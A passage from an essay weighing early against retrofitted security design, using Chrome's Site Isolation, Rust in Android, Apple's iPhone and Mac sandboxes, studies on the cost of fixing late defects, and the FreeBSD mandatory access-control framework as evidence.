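Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov (2019) report in *Site Isolation* that adding site isolation to Chrome, which people were already using, took five years. About 350 people contributed some 4,000 changes, which added or altered around 450,000 lines of code. Chrome needed 9–13% more memory, and pages took up to 2.25% longer to show their first content. Coding agents might reduce the labour today, but Google would still have to keep existing websites working.

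Much of the difficulty came from features designed to work with a whole page in one process. Chrome used to search a page for a word by going through every frame in turn. Now the main process has to collect results from several processes without revealing to one site what another contains.

Google also left gaps in the protection to avoid breaking websites:

- Chrome separates whole sites, such as example.com, but not the individual addresses within a site. Up to 13.4% of page loads used an old feature that lets pages at related addresses work together.
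- Pages can still load images and scripts from other sites, as they always could.
- Chrome blocks another site's data files only if it can confirm what they are. Many websites label their files incorrectly, so going by the labels alone would have blocked 20% of responses. By also checking how each file begins, Chrome reduced this to under 1%.

Google tested Site Isolation first on frames in browser extensions, which affected about 1% of page loads, and then with companies that volunteered, before turning it on for desktop users in 2018. Reis and colleagues received around 20 reports of implementation bugs, none serious enough to make them turn it off. On Android phones, Chrome isolated only sites that users log in to, according to Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document*.

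This is strong evidence that engineers can change a security architecture later. It also supports the claim about exposure. Between 2014 and 2018, Google received reports of 94 bugs that could let one site read another's pages, which Site Isolation is designed to stop. Google received nine such reports in the six months before the release and two in the six months after.

The retrofit benefited from the same-origin policy, which browsers have followed since the 1990s. The policy labels each page with the address it came from and limits what pages from different sites can do to each other. Most of the contact it allowed already used messages that did not need an immediate answer, so Google could move the pages into separate processes without affecting most websites. Engineers trying to separate a stranger's text from the user's own in an operating system have no comparable labels to build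 on.

Google had started Site Isolation to protect against browser bugs before researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown in January 2018. These attacks can use the processor's behaviour to read memory that a program should not be able to see. Browser makers responded by making clocks less precise, because the attacks usually rely on exact timing, and by adding protections to the code that runs scripts. These measures were incomplete, and some slowed certain tasks by up to 15%. Chrome could drop many of them once Site Isolation was in place.

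Firefox did not begin rolling out its own version until May 2021, according to The Hacker News (2021), which described the earlier patches as a "band-aid". Google's earlier start therefore gave Chrome's desktop users about three more years of protection against an unforeseen attack.

### Safer languages for new Android code

Much of Android's older code is written in C and C++, where a programming mistake can let an attacker read or change memory that should be out of reach. Rust, a newer language, prevents most such mistakes, largely by checking the code before it runs. Rewriting all of Android in Rust would have been an enormous job, so Google concentrated on using it for new code. New code also tends to contain more undiscovered flaws, because older code has had years of testing and repair.

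Memory-safety flaws in Android fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025). In 2025 they made up less than 20% of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time (Vander Stoep, 2025, *Rust in Android*). Google found about one-thousandth as many of these flaws in Rust as in the same amount of C and C++. Its developers also withdrew Rust changes a quarter as often and spent 25% less time reviewing them.

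These comparisons are observational. Teams may choose Rust for different kinds of work, and some flaws in newer code may not have been found yet. Still, the number of flaws fell sharply while most of the old code stayed in place, which suggests that a company can make its software much more secure without fixing all its existing code.

Apps don't depend on the language Android's system functions are written in, so Google could replace a component with one written in Rust without asking developers to change their apps. This avoided the main difficulty that the argument for early design predicts when security is added later. In a sense, Google built security in early for each new component, even though the system was old. The approach would have been much harder if Rust had required every app to call Android differently.

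### The same sandbox on the iPhone and the Mac

Apple opened the iPhone to other companies' apps in July 2008 and required all of them to run in a sandbox. The Mac already had decades of software when Apple introduced a sandbox for it in 2007, mainly for Apple's own system programs. Apple offered other developers a more usable version in 2011, and has required new apps in the Mac App Store to use the sandbox since June 2012.

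Apple built the Mac and iPhone sandboxes on the same kernel access-control framework, according to *A Decade of OS Access-Control Extensibility* (Watson, 2013). The technology therefore doesn't explain why the Mac was slower. Watson points out that many Mac apps assumed ambient authority, whereas iPhone developers had to work without it from the beginning.

*State of the Sandbox* (Blochberger, Rieck and colleagues, 2019) tested more than 13,000 Mac apps. About five years later, *R+R* (Pastukhova, Synytsia and Stulova) repeated the study with a different sample and added open-source apps.

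| Source of the apps | Sandboxed in the 2019 study | Sandboxed in the 2024 study |
|---|---|---|
| Mac App Store | 93.5% | 99.1% |
| MacUpdate, an independent download site | 10.9% | 26.1% |
| Open-source collections | Not tested | 17.8% |

The increase on MacUpdate is uncertain because the later study obtained results for only 564 MacUpdate apps, compared with 4,672 in the first. The gap between the two stores is much clearer. In 2019, Blochberger and colleagues found 173 apps in both stores, and 94 of them had a sandbox only in the App Store version. Many developers could evidently sandbox their apps but did so only when Apple required it. Apple still did not require sandboxing outside the App Store in April 2026, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *sandboxes* (2026).

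The late addition also made the Mac sandbox easier to bypass. A Mac app starts without a sandbox, and code inside its own process then sets one up. On the iPhone, the kernel enforces the sandbox and stops any app that lacks one. Blochberger and colleagues found six App Store apps running without protection because their settings began with an invisible text marker that the Mac's software misread. A malicious developer could have added the marker deliberately to avoid the sandbox, but Apple has since fixed the flaw.

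Strict rules can also keep out useful software. iMore's *The Mac App Store and the trouble with sandboxing* describes TextExpander, which replaces short abbreviations with longer text in any app. To do this, it has to monitor everything the user types, which the sandbox forbids, so its maker sold it outside the Mac App Store. iPhone users couldn't buy apps outside Apple's store, so they had to wait until 2014, when Apple allowed other companies' keyboards.

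The two systems differed in Apple's control over apps as well as in timing. Apple controlled the official source of iPhone apps and could enforce its rule on every developer. It could not do the same on the Mac without blocking programs that people had already bought. But Apple chose to have this control before the iPhone had any outside apps, and imposing it later would have been much harder.

Since macOS Mojave in 2018, Apple has required even Mac apps that remain outside the sandbox to get the user's consent before reaching certain private data. This retrofit is useful, but these apps can still open many ordinary files.

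### Where the hundredfold figures came from

People who favour early security often cite a broader rule that a mistake costs ten or a hundred times more to fix late in a project than at the beginning. Menzies, Nichols and colleagues looked for the origin of this rule and then tested it in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2016).

Nearly every citation found for the claim that errors cost more to fix later led back to Barry Boehm's 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics* or related work. Boehm used data from large projects at companies such as IBM and Bell Labs in the 1970s, when many programmers still worked with punched cards. His chart showed the cost of fixing an error rising about a hundredfold before delivery on large projects, and less steeply on small ones.

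Later writers often repeated the rule without new evidence. Menzies and colleagues examined a table that cited nine supposed studies of the effect, and found that only Boehm's figures came from real project data. Four of the others were invented examples, including one with a 250-fold rise in cost. Outside the table, engineers at Toshiba and IBM did report that defects in large projects cost 137 and 117 times more to fix after delivery, but Menzies and colleagues could not obtain the data to check these figures.

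They then compared repair times in 171 projects from 2006 to 2014. A typical design mistake took 11 minutes to fix during the design review and 13 minutes during system testing. For mistakes in the requirements, the time rose from 13 to 24 minutes, but this increase was not statistically significant. The only significant increase they found was threefold.

The study is good evidence against a universal rule, but it covers a limited range of work. The typical project had six people and lasted two months. All the teams used a development method with regular early reviews. Two of the researchers worked for the organization that had created and promoted that method. The data stop before delivery, so they leave out the cost of sending a fix to millions of devices or helping people whose data has leaked.

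The typical time to repair a defect, measured in minutes, is almost no help in estimating the cost of changing an architecture. Apple only had to correct one permission check to fix the Siri impersonation flaw, but for Site Isolation, Google had to change an assumption that code throughout the browser relied on.

Menzies and colleagues mention one project that comes closer, a missile defence system with a million lines of code. Changes to its design, including its architecture, took about twice as much effort as changes to its implementation and tests. Boehm attributed this result to the developers' early work on architectural risks. That supports early design, although the difference is much smaller than a factor of a hundred.

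UAC and Site Isolation are better guides to the cost of security retrofits than any general multiplier. Much of their cost came from keeping other developers' software running, and repair times measured inside one company would not include the work those developers had to do.

### The case for waiting

Designers who consider security early can still put the main boundary in a place that later proves insufficient, because they have to guess what they will need to protect. The designers of Unix and Windows NT concentrated on protecting users of the same computer from each other. According to Watson, the main task later became protecting one person from untrustworthy apps on their own device. Chrome's first designers protected the computer from websites, but as people put more of their private lives online, websites also needed protection from each other.

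Operating systems that put security first have struggled to attract users. MIT, General Electric and Bell Labs began developing Multics in the 1960s, with hardware-enforced layers of privilege. Only about 80 sites ever ran it, and the last one shut it down in 2000. Bell Labs left the project in 1969, and some of its researchers went on to create Unix, a simpler system whose descendants include macOS and iOS. Multics needed expensive mainframes, so its protections may not have been what held it back.

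A more recent example is seL4, a small kernel whose developers completed a computer-checked proof in 2009 that its code behaved as specified. It is used in specialised equipment such as drones, but not on ordinary desktops, where people want many existing apps and drivers that the proof does not cover. Governments and companies also bought "trusted" versions of Unix with stricter controls. Watson lists the problems with these systems as poor usability, performance and maintainability, and above all a lack of demand.

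Designers also learn from everyday use of a product about needs they would have trouble predicting. Microsoft learned from millions of prompts which programs needed administrator rights and how poorly people understood the dialogs. Researchers had proposed browsers that isolated websites before Google did, but Reis and colleagues say those designs could not handle the whole web. Google had to find out how many websites mislabelled their files before it could choose a rule that worked.

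These are good reasons not to settle every policy in advance, but weaker reasons to release a product with no boundary at all. This is because people's needs become clear through the software they use, and that software will also start to depend on whatever the first version allows.

### Leaving room for later rules

Ideas from unpopular systems can still reach ordinary users. Watson traces one example from PSOS, a design for a provably secure operating system that people never adopted. Its strict control of object types influenced a method called type enforcement, which developers later added to Linux as part of SELinux. Android phones now use SELinux as well.

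Designers can also build in places for security checks before they know what the rules should be. Watson and colleagues proposed a framework for this in 1999 for FreeBSD, an open-source version of Unix. When a program tries to write to a file, the kernel first calls the framework, which passes the request to each installed policy. If any policy denies the request, the kernel blocks the write. The kernel calls the framework at about 250 points, covering files, processes, network connections and other resources. A company can install a new policy without rewriting the kernel code at each point.

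The framework appeared in FreeBSD in 2003 as an experimental feature. Apple adopted it in 2007 for the Mac and in 2008 for the iPhone, and other companies used it in routers and firewalls. Apple could use the framework's checkpoints to enforce its sandbox, even though the designers could not have known in 1999 what an app store would require.

They also left space for labels on files, processes and network data without deciding what the labels should mean. Apple used this space for quarantine, a feature that marks downloaded files and can show the user which website they came from. These marks are a simple version of the origin labels that information-flow control needs.

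The framework's original design could only restrict access, so one company had to extend it to give auditors extra access. Apple had to add checks for parts of its kernel that FreeBSD did not have. The first version also slowed some operations, and FreeBSD did not include the framework in its standard kernel until 2009. Still, extending existing checkpoints is easier than finding every place in an old kernel that needs one. Microsoft's Execution Containers, with their single policy format, apply a similar idea to agents.

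Strict defaults make mistakes easier to correct. If a sandbox blocks something useful, its maker can add a permission, and existing apps will continue to work. Removing a permission that apps already use is much harder. Blochberger and colleagues found that Mac developers added permissions to new versions of their apps more than twice as often as they removed them. Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults therefore have an economic advantage as well. But strict defaults will delay some useful software, and a company that starts with them may lose customers to one that doesn't.
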